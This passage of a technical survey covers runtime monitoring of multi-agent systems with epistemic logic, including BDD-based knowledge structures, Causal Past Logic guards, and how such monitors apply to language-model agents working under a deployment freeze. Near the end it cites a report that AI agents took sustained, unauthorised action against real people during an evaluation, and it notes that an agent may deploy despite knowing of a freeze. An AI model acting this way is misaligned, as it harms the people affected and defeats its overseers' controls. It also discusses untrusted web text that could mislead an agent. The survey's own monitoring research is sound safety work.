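Knowledge structures have no equally simple counterpart to contraction, because any two states differ in some variable. Gattinger gives a symbolic test for bisimulation, which checks whether certain Boolean formulas are always true. The test can confirm that a given smaller structure is equivalent, but it does not find one. Removing unreachable states always shrinks a list, but it can enlarge a BDD because the new law also has to describe which states are reachable.

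### Benchmarks

SMCDEL is a model checker that implements these structures. In the muddy children puzzle, it handles 40 children in less than a second. DEMO-S5, a checker that lists all worlds, needs about 200 seconds for 12 children. With 40 children there are about a trillion worlds at the start, but the law's BDD never has more than about 400 nodes. SMCDEL's version for belief structures is slower, taking about 15 seconds for 12 children.

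Most of this advantage comes from never building the list of worlds. Van Benthem and colleagues also tested a version that first generated the explicit model and then converted it. That version was slower than DEMO-S5 for small groups and only slightly faster for groups of nine or more children.

Running time on the dining cryptographers protocol depends heavily on the form of the updates. Gattinger compared SMCDEL with MCMAS and MCTK, another symbolic checker for knowledge and time, on the protocol for a ring of cryptographers. The table gives the running times in seconds.

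| Cryptographers | SMCDEL, one combined announcement | SMCDEL, separate announcements | MCTK | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 15 | 0.14 | 26.92 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.14 | no result | 0.37 | 3.63 |
| 80 | 0.19 | no result | 37.83 | 465.17 |

The combined announcement reveals only whether the number of "different" answers is odd, so it gives the agents less information than the real protocol. A monitor receives messages one at a time, so the column for separate announcements is the better guide to its workload.

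Monitors do benefit from the way BDD software stores and reuses intermediate results. In a puzzle where two players publicly tell each other their cards without revealing them to a third, SMCDEL tested 1,290 possible announcements in 1.6 seconds. A monitor that tests many requirements against the same law should get a similar speedup.

Explicit models are faster when there are few worlds with an irregular pattern. In the sum and product puzzle, one person knows the sum of two numbers and another knows their product. Each works out the numbers from what the other says. With sums up to 100, only 2,352 pairs are possible. DEMO-S5, which uses an explicit model, found the solution in 0.77 seconds, while SMCDEL took 1.27. SMCDEL's law has to state that one number is the product of two others, and multiplication tends to produce large BDDs.

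### Zero-suppressed diagrams

*Exploiting Asymmetry in Logic Puzzles* (Miedema and Gattinger, 2023) tests whether a different rule for leaving out nodes saves memory. A variable missing from a path can be true or false in a BDD, but must be false in a zero-suppressed decision diagram (ZDD). ZDDs therefore suit laws under which most variables are false in most states. The paper also tests other variants, including one in which a missing variable must be true.

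| Puzzle | Stage | BDD nodes | Standard ZDD nodes | Nodes if missing means true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 cryptographers | start | 29 | 94 | 106 |
| 13 cryptographers | after 12 announcements | 53,342 | 49,156 | 49,246 |
| Sum and product, sums up to 100 | start | 22,438 | 13,514 | 11,279 |

At the start of the cryptographers' protocol, the coins can fall in any way, so a BDD omits them, while a ZDD needs nodes for them. As the announcements restrict the coins, the ZDD becomes slightly smaller than the BDD. Both diagrams still nearly double in size with each late announcement, which is consistent with SMCDEL's difficulty with separate announcements.

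For sum and product, the best variant halves the number of nodes to 11,279, which is still far more than the 2,352 worlds in the list. In the muddy children puzzle, the best variant changes as the puzzle progresses, and on average none beats a BDD with a standard optimisation. The experiments compared only memory. SMCDEL builds ZDDs more slowly than BDDs, so for a monitor that updates its diagram after every event, the extra time could outweigh the memory saved.

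### Why short descriptions make checking harder

Testing a knowledge formula on an explicit model takes polynomial time. Behnke and colleagues proved in 2025 that the same task is PSPACE-complete on knowledge structures, even without announcements or events. Adding public announcements or general events does not raise the complexity, and the same holds for belief structures.

The hardness proof uses quantified Boolean formulas, such as ∀x ∃y (x ↔ y), "for every value of x there is a value of y that equals it". Deciding whether such formulas are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. Behnke and colleagues translate each formula into a question about knowledge. The law allows every assignment, agent 1 observes everything except x, and agent 2 observes everything except y. "Agent 1 knows" then means "for both values of x", and "agent 2 considers it possible" means "for some value of y".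 The quantified formula is therefore true exactly if the following knowledge formula is:

K₁ ¬K₂ ¬(x ↔ y)

Longer formulas need one agent for each block of variables with the same quantifier, and one more knowledge operator for each block.

This is compatible with the polynomial result because the two results measure the size of the input differently. A law that allows every assignment of 30 variables is very short, but the corresponding explicit model has about a billion worlds. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of worlds can therefore take time exponential in the number of variables.

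The simplest requirements are still easy to check. To test K_E ¬p, the monitor can set the Executor's observed variables to their actual values in the law's BDD, set p to true, and search for a path to the final node "true". The Executor knows ¬p if and only if no such path exists. The search visits each node at most once, so it takes time proportional to the size of the diagram, which may itself be large.

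For nested knowledge, the monitor has to compute the inner formula for all states, which means removing unobserved variables from a diagram. This can add nodes, although Behnke and colleagues describe it as deleting variables and nodes. Suppose a diagram branches on a number k from 1 to 10 and then checks whether service k is frozen and has a patch waiting. The diagram is small in any variable order that puts k first. Removing k by taking "for some k" leaves the formula "some service is frozen and has a patch waiting", whose diagram has 2,048 nodes if the order separates the freeze variables from the patch variables.

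SMCDEL can therefore need exponential memory. Behnke and colleagues give an algorithm that needs only polynomial memory. It stores the updates as a list and never computes the new law. To test K_i φ, it goes through all assignments one at a time and checks whether each would have survived the updates. This can take exponential time. With 20 variables, it has to check about a million assignments for each knowledge operator, which may be acceptable, but with 60 it has to check more than 10^18.

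### Programs instead of diagrams

Another compact representation, called a succinct model, gives each agent a mental program that can transform the current world into any world the agent considers possible. The program can set a variable to true or false, test a formula, choose between two programs, run one after the other, or require that two programs lead to the same world. For an Executor that observes everything except p, the program is "set p to true or set p to false", while the formula Ω_E needs a condition for every other variable to keep its value the same. For an Executor that observes nothing, Ω_E is just "true", but the program has to set every variable.

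Model checking on succinct models is also PSPACE-complete. According to Behnke and colleagues, the only existing implementation covers public announcements but not general events.

Converting between programs and BDDs can greatly increase the size of the representation. Behnke and colleagues prove that some short programs have exponentially large BDDs. Their proof fixes the variable order, and its example is again a formula like "some service is frozen and has a patch waiting", so a better order would keep that BDD small. Their translation from BDDs to programs always produces programs of exponential length, and they conjecture that no translation can avoid this in every case.

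The relation proposed as a likely example, which links each state to itself if exactly half the variables are true, does not support the conjecture. A mental program may test any formula, and "exactly half the variables are true" can be written as a formula of polynomial length, so a single test expresses the relation. The conjecture remains open.

### Choosing a representation

Explicit models work well when the monitored agents keep learning about the same few facts, because contraction then keeps the model small. They also work well for problems with a few thousand worlds and complicated arithmetic relations between variables.

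A symbolic structure is the better choice when there are many facts, the agents are uncertain about most of them, and a short rule, or law, describes which combinations are possible. The designer should write this law directly, as Behnke and colleagues recommend, because generating the worlds first would use the memory the structure is meant to save. Public announcements add no variables, although the law's diagram can still grow.

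If a system exchanges private messages for months, its designer also needs a plan for discarding variables. The monitor can remove variables whose values the law has fixed, but others accumulate, such as a record of which notices the Executor has read. If few states remain after a public announcement, the monitor can list them, contract the list, and then either continue with that explicit model or write a new law for it.

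## Monitoring without a central observer

The monitors described so far receive events in a single sequence, as if one observer saw them all. Agents that run separately and exchange messages with unpredictable delays have no such observer. Suppose the Planner records a freeze and sends a notice at 11:59, the Executor deploys at 12:00, and the notice arrives at 12:01. A log sorted by time lists the freeze before the deployment, although the Executor could not have known about the freeze when it deployed. If the agents' clocks disagree, the log may also list the events in the wrong order.

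What an agent can have learned by some event depends on that event's causal past. Event e is in the causal past of event f if a path leads from e to f, where each step goes either to the same agent's next event or from the sending of a message to its receipt. An event also belongs to its own causal past. In the example, neither the freeze nor the deployment is in the causal past of the other.

A central monitor could check every order of events consistent with the messages instead of relying on one log. *Partial Order RV* describes an algorithm for this, but in the worst case the computation grows like the number of events raised to the power of the number of processes. For 1,000 events and four agents, that is 10^12. Having the agent that must decide evaluate the requirement itself, using only its causal past, takes much less computation.

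### Causal Past Logic

*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) develops a logic for such decisions and builds it into ZipperGen, a Python framework for coordinating language-model agents. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) describes how ZipperGen turns a single program for the whole workflow into deadlock-free local programs, one for each agent. Each branch or loop has an owner, the agent that evaluates its condition (the guard). ZipperGen sends the outcome to the other agents that need it, but this gives the owner no information about remote events before it decides.

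In Bollig's main example, an Orchestrator sends a patch to a TestRunner and a Security agent, and later proposes to a Committer that the patch be merged. The reviewers can send further reports after their first one. The Committer may merge only if both have approved this version of the patch, the "candidate", and no later objection is visible. The guard is:

@TestRunner.candidate = candidate ∧ @Security.candidate = candidate
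∧ @TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed)
∧ @Security((status ≠ critical ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = cleared)

| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y φ | φ was true at this agent's previous event |
| φ S ψ | ψ was true at this agent's current event or an earlier one, and φ has been true at all its events since |
| @A(φ) | φ is true at the latest event of agent A in the causal past |
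| @A.x | the value of variable x at that event |

The TestRunner sets its status to "pending" when it starts on a new candidate. Without the condition status ≠ pending, a pass for the previous candidate would still count while the tests for the new one were running.

If no event of A is visible yet, @A(φ) is false, and so is any comparison that uses @A.x. The position of a negation therefore matters. Before the Committer has received anything from the TestRunner, @TestRunner(status ≠ failed) is false but ¬@TestRunner(status = failed) is true. Using the second formula would let the Committer merge an untested patch.

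The Committer's guard and a monitor with a central log can reach different decisions when a later test fails and the report is still in transit. A monitor that reads one log sorted by sending time finds the failure and blocks the merge. The Committer merges the faulty patch because the latest TestRunner event it can see is a pass, which makes its guard true. Blocking the merge would have been better, but the Committer had no information about the failure yet.

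### How the monitor works

Each agent keeps a vector clock, which has one counter per agent. For example, the TestRunner's counter in the Committer's clock gives the number of TestRunner events in the Committer's causal past. Each agent also keeps a table with a row for every agent it has heard from. The row for agent B contains the truth value of every guard in the workflow, and of each guard's parts, at B's latest visible event. It also contains the values of any variables that guards read remotely.

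At each event, the agent's monitor does the following:

1. If the event is the receipt of a message, compare the clock in the message with the agent's own. Wherever the message has the higher count, copy its count and its row.
2. Set aside the truth values from the agent's own previous event.
3. Add one to the agent's own counter and update its variables.
4. Evaluate all formulas, starting with the shortest, and store the results in the agent's own row. The formula φ S ψ is true if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true at the previous event.
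5. If the event is the sending of a message, attach the clock and the table to it.

The next table traces a run of the code review without the Security agent. Each clock lists the counters for the TestRunner, the Orchestrator and the Committer, in that order. The last column shows the value in the acting agent's table for the TestRunner's part of the guard, (status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed.

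| Event | Clock afterwards | Test condition |
|---|---|---|
| The Orchestrator sends candidate 7 to the TestRunner | (0, 1, 0) | no entry |
| The TestRunner receives it and sets "pending" | (1, 1, 0) | false |
| The tests pass | (2, 1, 0) | true |
| The TestRunner sends the result to the Committer | (3, 1, 0) | true |
| The Committer receives the result | (3, 1, 1) | true |
| A later test fails | (4, 1, 0) | false |
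| The TestRunner sends a failure report | (5, 1, 0) | false |
| The Orchestrator proposes merging candidate 7 | (0, 2, 0) | no entry |
| The Committer receives the proposal | (3, 2, 2) | true |
| The Committer evaluates the guard and merges | (3, 2, 3) | true |
| The Committer receives the failure report | (5, 2, 4) | false |

The proposal arrives with the clock (0, 2, 0). Its count for the Orchestrator is higher than the Committer's, so the Committer copies that row. Its count for the TestRunner is lower, so the Committer keeps its own. When the failure report arrives, its count of 5 for the TestRunner exceeds the Committer's 3, so the Committer copies the new row and the guard becomes false, but the Committer has already merged the patch.

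The counters also handle messages that arrive out of order. If the failure report had arrived before the pass, the Committer would have kept the newer row because its count of 5 is higher than the pass's count of 3. The agent still processes the contents of the late message, so a Committer that copied each reported status into its own variable would overwrite "failed" with "passed". The guard therefore refers to the TestRunner's status instead.

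*Efficient decentralized monitoring of safety in distributed systems* (Sen, Vardhan and colleagues, 2004) introduced the underlying scheme. Its logic assumes that every process knows the initial values of remote variables, whereas Bollig treats those values as undefined until a message arrives.

### Correctness and cost

Bollig proves that after an agent's monitor processes an event, it has the correct truth value for each guard at that event. The main case in the proof is the receipt of a message. Any event of agent B visible to the receiver after the message arrives was either already visible to the receiver or visible to the sender when it sent the message. Each of these two sets of events is an initial stretch of B's history, so their union is the longer of the two. The higher of the two counts is therefore correct, and the row that comes with it describes B's latest visible event.

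Bollig also formalised the definitions, the update procedure and this theorem in the proof checker Lean. The formalisation does not cover the size bounds or the step from mathematical functions to finite tables and executable code. The theorem does not guarantee that recorded values are accurate. If a TestRunner records "passed" without having run the tests, the guard will be true.

Each agent stores about L × F truth values and L × V data values, where L is the number of agents, F is the number of formulas (counting subformulas) and V is the number of remotely read variables. The code-review guard has four agents, 16 formulas and one such variable, so each agent stores 64 truth values, 16 more from its previous event, four data values and four counters. The number of entries does not grow during the run, unlike the number of worlds under product update.

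The counters grow without limit. Without them, agents would need another way to decide whether a sender has newer information about a third agent. No deterministic protocol with finitely many states can do this if channels can hold any number of messages. *Gossiping in Message-Passing Systems* (Bollig, Fortin and Gastin, 2018) gives a nondeterministic finite-state protocol, but it guarantees only that some accepting run contains the right information, which does not help an agent that has to decide immediately. In practice the counters' growth is harmless, since 20 bits are enough for a million events.

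Monitors don't need counters for simpler questions. *Distributed runtime verification by past-CTL and the field calculus* (Audrito, Damiani and colleagues, 2022) describes how to monitor conditions on paths through the causal past with one bit per temporal operator. This is enough to check whether some test has passed, because the monitor never has to determine which of two reports is newer.

In Bollig's measurements, the code-review guard took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. Each message carries a row for every agent, so increasing the number of agents from 2 to 32 in another test raised the added data from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes. In the largest test, with 128 conditions on 128 variables, processing a message took about 3 milliseconds and the data took up 58 kilobytes. These times do not include encoding or transmission.

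There is no evaluation on realistic workflows yet. Bollig had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write two small workflows from short descriptions, three times each, and all six final versions gave the expected results. In one run, the model first put S outside the @ operator, so the formula described the wrong agent's history, but the model's own tests exposed the mistake.

### Message chains and knowledge

When a guard is true, its owner knows that what the guard states is true. This is because the monitor computes the guard only from the owner's own events and the messages the owner has received, so the result is the same in every execution that looks the same to the owner. By the correctness theorem, the result is also correct in all of those executions. In the code review, the Committer knows that the latest TestRunner event it can see satisfies the test condition, but a test could have failed since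 then without the Committer knowing.

Chandy and Misra (1985), in *How Processes Learn*, show that this gap is hard to close. In their model, agents communicate only by messages, remember all their own events and have no clocks. They prove two theorems about how knowledge changes:

- **Gain:** if agent j does not know φ, and later K_i K_j φ is true, then a chain of messages has led from j to i in the meantime.
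- **Loss:** if K_i K_j φ is true, and later j does not know φ, then a chain of messages has led from i to j in the meantime.

More deeply nested knowledge requires a longer chain. If the Executor does not know p at first, and a third agent later knows that the Planner knows that the Executor knows p, the chain must run from the Executor through the Planner to the third agent.

As a simple case of the first theorem, suppose the Planner itself now declares and lifts freezes. It declares one, and no chain of messages leads from the declaration to the Executor. If we remove the declaration and every event that depends on it, the remaining sequence is still possible, because every message received in it was also sent in it. The Executor's own events are the same in both sequences, but the shorter one has no freeze, so the Executor does not know p.

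The loss theorem implies that the freeze rule □(d_E → K_E ¬p) restricts the Planner as well as the Executor. Suppose the Executor knows that there is no freeze. Since the Planner controls the freeze, the Executor also knows that the Planner knows this. By the theorem, the Planner cannot declare a freeze until it has received a message from the Executor, directly or through others. If it could, the Executor could never rule out a freeze declared a moment ago. Agents without clocks can therefore follow the rule and still deploy only if the Planner gives up the right to declare a freeze until the Executor returns its permission to deploy. The Committer would need the same kind of arrangement with the TestRunner to know that no failure report is on its way.

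Clocks allow another solution, and Chandy and Misra note that most of their results no longer hold once the model includes time. If the Planner promises not to declare a freeze before five o'clock and the Executor has a reliable clock, the Executor knows ¬p until then without sending anything. Time-outs are also the only way to detect that another agent has crashed, since a crashed agent sends no messages. A guard by itself cannot detect a crash, so the Committer's guard can stay true long after the TestRunner has crashed.

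Chandy and Misra also prove that agents without clocks can neither gain nor lose common knowledge. Common knowledge could change only through an event that happens at every agent simultaneously, but in their model each event happens at a single agent.

Guards can express some nested knowledge. When the Planner evaluates @Executor(@Planner(status = freeze)), the result is true if, as of the latest Executor event visible to the Planner, the latest Planner event visible to the Executor had the status freeze. Like K_P K_E p, this requires a chain from the Planner to the Executor and back.

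A general test of K_i φ can also detect knowledge that a guard misses. Suppose the company freezes exactly one of two services and tells each service's agent only about that service. If the first agent tells an Executor that the first service is open, the Executor knows that the second is frozen. The guard @Second.status = frozen is still false, because no event of the second agent is visible to the Executor. To detect this knowledge, a monitor needs belief sets, which require exponential resources, and a model of what the company can do, while the guard needs only one row per agent and no model of alternatives.

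### Adding communication where knowledge is missing

In *Monitoring distributed systems using knowledge*, Graf, Peled and Quinton (2011) use a model of the system to compute in advance what each process knows in each of its local states. They want at least one process to know immediately whenever a requirement ψ on the state of the whole system becomes false. Before each step, at least one process must therefore know either that ψ will be false afterwards or that the step will not turn ψ from true to false. If no single process knows either, two or more processes temporarily synchronise and pool their information.

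Let ψ be "nobody is deploying during a freeze". An Executor that cannot see the calendar does not know whether deploying would violate ψ, so it has to synchronise with the Planner first. The method is meant to detect violations, not prevent them, so the Executor may then deploy even during a freeze, but some process will know about the violation.

Graf and colleagues tested this on simulated train stations, where each track segment is a process that observes only itself and its neighbours. The violation to detect is a partial gridlock, in which every segment that meets at an intersection has a train heading towards it. The first station, with six trains, has 820,368 reachable states and needed no extra synchronisation. The second, with seven trains, has 1,173,822 reachable states, and two processes had to synchronise in only one of them, to avoid a new deadlock.

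The method needs few synchronisations partly because it can block steps. In the first station, it blocked a move because neither process could determine whether the move would cause a gridlock, and this made one type of gridlock impossible. The monitor therefore changes the system it observes, but it detects a violation at the step that causes it, whereas a causal-past guard has to wait for a message.

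### Decentralised diagnosis

If the monitors cannot communicate, each agent can run its own belief-set monitor and raise an alarm as soon as it knows of an error. Bollig's lecture notes define when this is enough. A system is positively codiagnosable if, within some fixed number of steps after every error, at least one agent knows that the error has occurred. It is negatively codiagnosable if, as long as no error has occurred, at least one agent always knows that none had occurred up to a fixed number of steps ago.

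These two properties coincide for a single observer but not for several. Suppose that whenever the notice service loses a notice, it alerts either the Planner or the Executor one step later. One of them then always detects the loss. But when no notice has been lost, neither can confirm this, because each must allow that the other was alerted.

The reverse happens if the service handles a single notice and confirms its delivery to only one of the two agents. If the notice is delivered, the agent that receives the confirmation knows immediately that it was not lost. If the notice is lost, neither agent receives a confirmation, but each considers it possible that the other did, so neither ever detects the loss. In both systems, the agents have distributed knowledge of the answer and would only need to share their observations to learn it.

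### Proving the monitors' protocol correct

When monitors exchange messages, a designer has to show that the messages are sufficient. Achilleos, Anastasiadi and colleagues prove this in *Epistemic logic for verifying runtime verification communication protocols* for monitors that each watch one part of a system. Their example could be adapted to the freeze by using ten release systems that must always agree on whether a freeze is in force. Let f_r mean "system r shows a freeze".

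Achilleos and colleagues arrange the ten monitors in a ring. At each step, a monitor sends a message only to its right-hand neighbour, and only if its own system shows a freeze; silence means that there is no freeze. This takes at most ten messages per step, compared with 90 if every monitor reported to all the others.

The proof assumes it is common knowledge that, for each monitor r, whenever f_r is true, monitors r and r + 1 both know it. Suppose f_r is false. Monitor r + 1 cannot know f_r, because only true things can be known, and by negative introspection it knows that it does not know f_r. It also knows that it would know f_r if f_r were true, so it can conclude that f_r is false.

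Each monitor thus has the value shown by its left-hand neighbour's system. If the ten systems do not all show the same value, the value must change somewhere around the ring, and the monitor just after the change detects the violation. The monitor just before the change receives no message from the one after it, although Achilleos and colleagues write that both detect the mismatch. At least two monitors still detect the violation, because the value must also change back elsewhere on the ring.

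The proof covers one step at a time and only this combination of protocol and requirement. It also depends on every message arriving before the step ends. If all ten systems show a freeze and one message gets lost, the receiver treats the missing message as a sign that its neighbour shows no freeze, and raises a false alarm.

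## Applying the method to language-model agents

The monitors described so far read formal events, such as "the Planner sends a notice". Language-model agents write to each other in ordinary language, and many of their tools return free text. Before a monitor can update its model, a person or a program has to translate a message such as "please hold all pushes until Monday" into an event about p. The correctness proofs in the earlier sections take the events as given, so they do not cover translation mistakes.

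### From a message to a decision

A monitor for the Planner and the Executor takes five steps:

1. Choose the facts to track. The designer lists the facts that the requirements mention, here p, and any others needed to establish them. Each additional independent fact can double the number of worlds.
2. Classify each message or tool result as an event. "Please hold all pushes until Monday" could declare a freeze, suggest one or repeat an old notice.
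3. Decide who received it, and who can tell that the others received it.
4. Update the state, for example a belief set, a possible-world model or the tables of Causal Past Logic.
5. Permit or block the action. For □(d_E → K_E ¬p), the monitor releases a deployment only if K_E ¬p is true. The designer decides whether "undecided" blocks the deployment or sends the question to a person.

The third step is easier for software agents than for people. The program that runs the agents assembles the text for each call to a language model, so it can record exactly which messages each agent's input contained. If the agents read a shared channel at different times, a message in it is not a public announcement, and the monitor should use an event model in which each agent may or may not have read the message.

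The second step is harder. If the classifier cannot choose between two readings of a message, the monitor can keep both as candidates for the actual event and return "undecided" when they lead to different verdicts. This takes more memory, but it avoids deleting worlds based on a guess.

The classifier also has to consider the source of a statement. If the Executor retrieves a web page containing the sentence "the freeze is over", the event is "the Executor reads a page with this sentence". That event doesn't rule out that the freeze is still in effect, unless such pages are always right. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a related safeguard in the system CaMeL, which keeps trusted control flow separate from untrusted data.

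### Three meanings of "the agent knows"

If a freeze notice is in the Executor's input, "the Executor knows p" can mean three things:

| Meaning | Possible test | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The information reached the Executor | Check what its inputs contained and what follows from them | The notice never arrived, or was out of date |
| It would answer correctly if asked | Ask it whether a freeze is in force | The model overlooks the notice in a long input |
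| It uses the information when acting | Run the same task with and without the notice and compare the actions | The model answers correctly and deploys anyway |

In epistemic logic, a verdict that K_E p is true means only that the information reached the Executor, so it does not predict how the Executor will answer or act.

Asking the Executor can also change the result. The question puts the freeze into its input, so a correct answer does not show that it would have considered the freeze unprompted. A monitor can avoid this side effect by asking a copy of the agent instead.

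A correct answer does not ensure that an agent will hold back either, because the model may not use the information when it acts. During a routine cyber evaluation, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to its *Incident Report*. To prevent deployments during a freeze, a company therefore has to control the deployment tool itself, whatever the Executor knows.

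### Logical omniscience and lost context

Under the truth clause for K_i, an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. This idealisation is called logical omniscience. Suppose the Executor has read in three separate messages that nobody may deploy while an audit is open, that the audit opens on Tuesday, and that today is Tuesday. If p is the proposition that nobody may deploy once the audit opens today, K_E p is true even if the messages are far apart in the Executor's input and the model never connects them.

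He and colleagues use a remedy that Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed in 1987. An awareness structure adds a set of formulas that each agent is aware of in each world. With A_i φ for "agent i is aware of φ", explicit knowledge is

X_i φ = K_i φ ∧ A_i φ.

A monitor could count the Executor as aware of p only if its current input states that there is a freeze. In the audit example, X_E p then stays false until some agent writes the conclusion down. The logic does not compute the awareness sets, so the designer must choose a rule for them. A strict rule like this one produces false alarms whenever the model draws the conclusion without writing it down.

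Another assumption, perfect recall, fails when an agent loses context. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so agent software often summarises long conversations. Wetzk (2026), in *Epi-Logic*, notes that repeated summaries erode detail. If a summary can drop the freeze notice, observational semantics is a better choice than perfect recall, with the Executor's current input as its local state. The choice is less clear if the Executor can search its old messages, because the notice is then available but has no effect until the Executor looks for it.

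A model can also lose track of information still in its input. Laban and colleagues, whom He and colleagues cite, found that models performed 39 percent worse on average when a task was spread over several turns than when it came in one. The models often kept an early wrong assumption even after later turns contradicted it. K_E p is true in such a case, so the logic alone cannot detect the problem.

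### Grounded Continuation

He and colleagues built and tested a verifier, Grounded Continuation, that checks whether an agent's next output is supported by statements that still hold in the conversation. A language model called the Interpreter assigns each message one or more of eight operations. Ordinary code then applies these operations to a dependency map, which stores a record for each claim, linked to the records that support it.

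| Operation | Example | Main effect on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | "The calendar shows a freeze." | adds an active record |
| Hypothesise | "The payment bug may be the reason." | adds an active record with links to its support |
| Support | "The bug report came in an hour earlier." | links the claim to new evidence |
| Undermine | "That bug doesn't affect releases." | labels the claim "weakened" |
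| Revise | "No, the bug is not the reason." | labels the claim "abandoned" |
| Resolve | "Confirmed, it's the audit." | labels an existing claim "resolved" |
| Expand awareness | "There's a database migration too." | adds a new proposition |
| Question | "When does the freeze end?" | stores an open question |

Suppose the Executor proposes to deploy because the freeze is over, and this claim rests on a message from the Planner. The verifier starts at the record for the Executor's claim and follows every link. It accepts the claim only if every record it reaches is active or resolved. If the Planner has withdrawn the message, the verifier rejects the claim. Following the links in reverse from the withdrawn message finds every other conclusion that depended on it.

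The check visits each record and link at most once, so it runs in linear time, and it doesn't call a language model. Finding everything that depends on a withdrawn record took less than half a microsecond in conversations of up to 2,000 turns. That time covers only the walk through the map, and the Interpreter must first process every message, which used about 495,000 tokens for a 32,000-token text. The shorter prompts saved that many tokens after about 15 questions. The proof assumes that the proposed output has already been matched to the right record.

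The map also includes a possible-world model, and updating it does not scale linearly with the length of the conversation. With the 15 propositions in the debugging example, the model can have 2^15 = 32,768 worlds.

The check uses only the links and labels, not the worlds, so "grounded" does not imply that K_i φ is true for any agent. For example, if the company tells only the Planner that the freeze is over, and the message is in the shared map, the verifier can accept a claim by the Executor based on that message.

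The rules for the possible-world model also fail when facts change. An observation of p deletes every world without a freeze. If someone later says that there is no freeze, the rule for "revise" deletes every world with one. Taken literally, the two rules leave no worlds, so every knowledge formula counts as true. The grounding check still works because it doesn't use the worlds, but a designer who wants to test K_E ¬p on this model needs to add events that change facts.

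The check also wrongly treats all recorded support as necessary. For example, the Executor might claim that the freeze is over based on a calendar entry, and a status message might later support the claim. If the message is then withdrawn, the check marks the claim as ungrounded, even though the calendar entry still supports it. A monitor that blocks deployments would raise a false alarm in this case.

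### Results on changing facts

He and colleagues measured whether the map helps language models answer questions about facts that change. In ReviseQA, the model must determine whether a conclusion still holds after each of seven edits to a set of premises. In FactConsolidation, the model reads a long list of facts, 35 to 40 percent of which are replaced later in the list, and must give the current values. The table shows ReviseQA results for the weakest and strongest of the five models when they read the raw text, when a search program retrieved relevant passages, and when the verifier supplied the records. In these runs, the verifier received its updates from the benchmark in structured form.

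| Share of correct results | Model | Raw text | Retrieval | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReviseQA, first two edits both right | Qwen2.5-7B | 12.7% | 35.6% | 54.4% |
| | GPT-4o | 47.6% | 50.8% | 62.8% |
| ReviseQA, all seven edits right | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8% | 14.9% | 20.2% |
| | GPT-4o | 16.1% | 24.2% | 34.8% |
| FactConsolidation, one fact needed | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3% | 46.3% | 97.5% |
| | GPT-4o | 40.0% | 95.0% | 97.8% |
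| FactConsolidation, chain of facts needed | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.5% | 4.0% | 64.2% |
| | GPT-4o | 6.0% | 13.0% | 73.8% |

GPT-4o read the raw text of only the shortest FactConsolidation list. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the differences between columns are more informative than the absolute scores. Even with the right records, GPT-4o answered correctly after all seven edits in only about a third of the ReviseQA scenarios, so supplying current information did not ensure correct conclusions.

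The benefit seems to come from tracking changes. On BEAM, a benchmark of long open-ended conversations, the verifier scored 0.249 and retrieval scored 0.202 on questions involving a premise that was later revised in the conversation. When every premise still held, the scores were 0.347 and 0.353, and the difference was not significant for any model.

He and colleagues also tested the search for dependent conclusions on 64 cases, with the correct links supplied. Following the links all the way found exactly the affected steps in every case, while following only direct links did so in 13. GPT-4o also made no mistakes when given only the relevant chain of steps, but made three when given the full 51,000-token text. For this task, the map's main advantages are therefore speed and, if the links are correct, a guaranteed result.

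### Errors in classification

When the Interpreter built the map from raw text, the results on ReviseQA and FactConsolidation barely changed. The Interpreter recorded a removal in 4,355 of the 4,361 ReviseQA steps that withdrew a relevant premise. But both benchmarks state each fact separately and plainly.

Classification was much less reliable in a more natural conversation, in which three engineers debug a failing system. The best Interpreter, Claude Sonnet 4, assigned exactly the right operations to 63 percent of messages, and GPT-4o to 52 percent. At the four turns where a claim's status or the set of topics changed, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 30 percent of the time and GPT-4o 50 percent. These turns matter most for monitoring, because if the Interpreter misses that the Planner has withdrawn "the freeze is over", the verifier keeps accepting deployments that rely on that claim. The percentages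 are rough because the conversation has only 13 turns and He and colleagues wrote it themselves.

A designer could also ask the language model directly who knows what. *Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) tests this kind of reasoning with variants of the muddy children puzzle. The model plays one of ten agents and has to work out its own status from what it sees and what the others have answered. Each agent sees all the others in the symmetric version and a random selection of them in the asymmetric version. The experiment was also designed to separate reasoning from recognition, so the puzzles include both familiar stories and new ones, such as one about gymnasts who learn which of their rivals reached a final.

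The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 if every answer is right.

| Model | Symmetric, familiar | Symmetric, new | Asymmetric, familiar | Asymmetric, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

A new story had little effect on how the models did on the symmetric puzzles, which a short formula solves, but changing who sees whom had a large effect. Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models mostly matched the puzzles to a familiar pattern instead of tracking what each agent could rule out.

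These models are no longer the strongest available, and newer ones may do better. The scoring was also strict, counting only the first line of each response. The prompt asked for the answer before the explanation, which puts models that don't reason before responding at a disadvantage. "I don't know" was never the right answer, so a cautious model could score worse than one that guessed.

Ordinary code solves the asymmetric puzzles easily. The announcement is always that at least eight of the ten agents have the status in question, which leaves 56 possible worlds, and the solver that Gabay and colleagues used to check the answers eliminates worlds round by round. Agents in a real workflow also see different selections of each other's messages, so their situation is closer to the asymmetric version. It therefore seems sensible to have the language model classify single messages and have code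 track the possible worlds.

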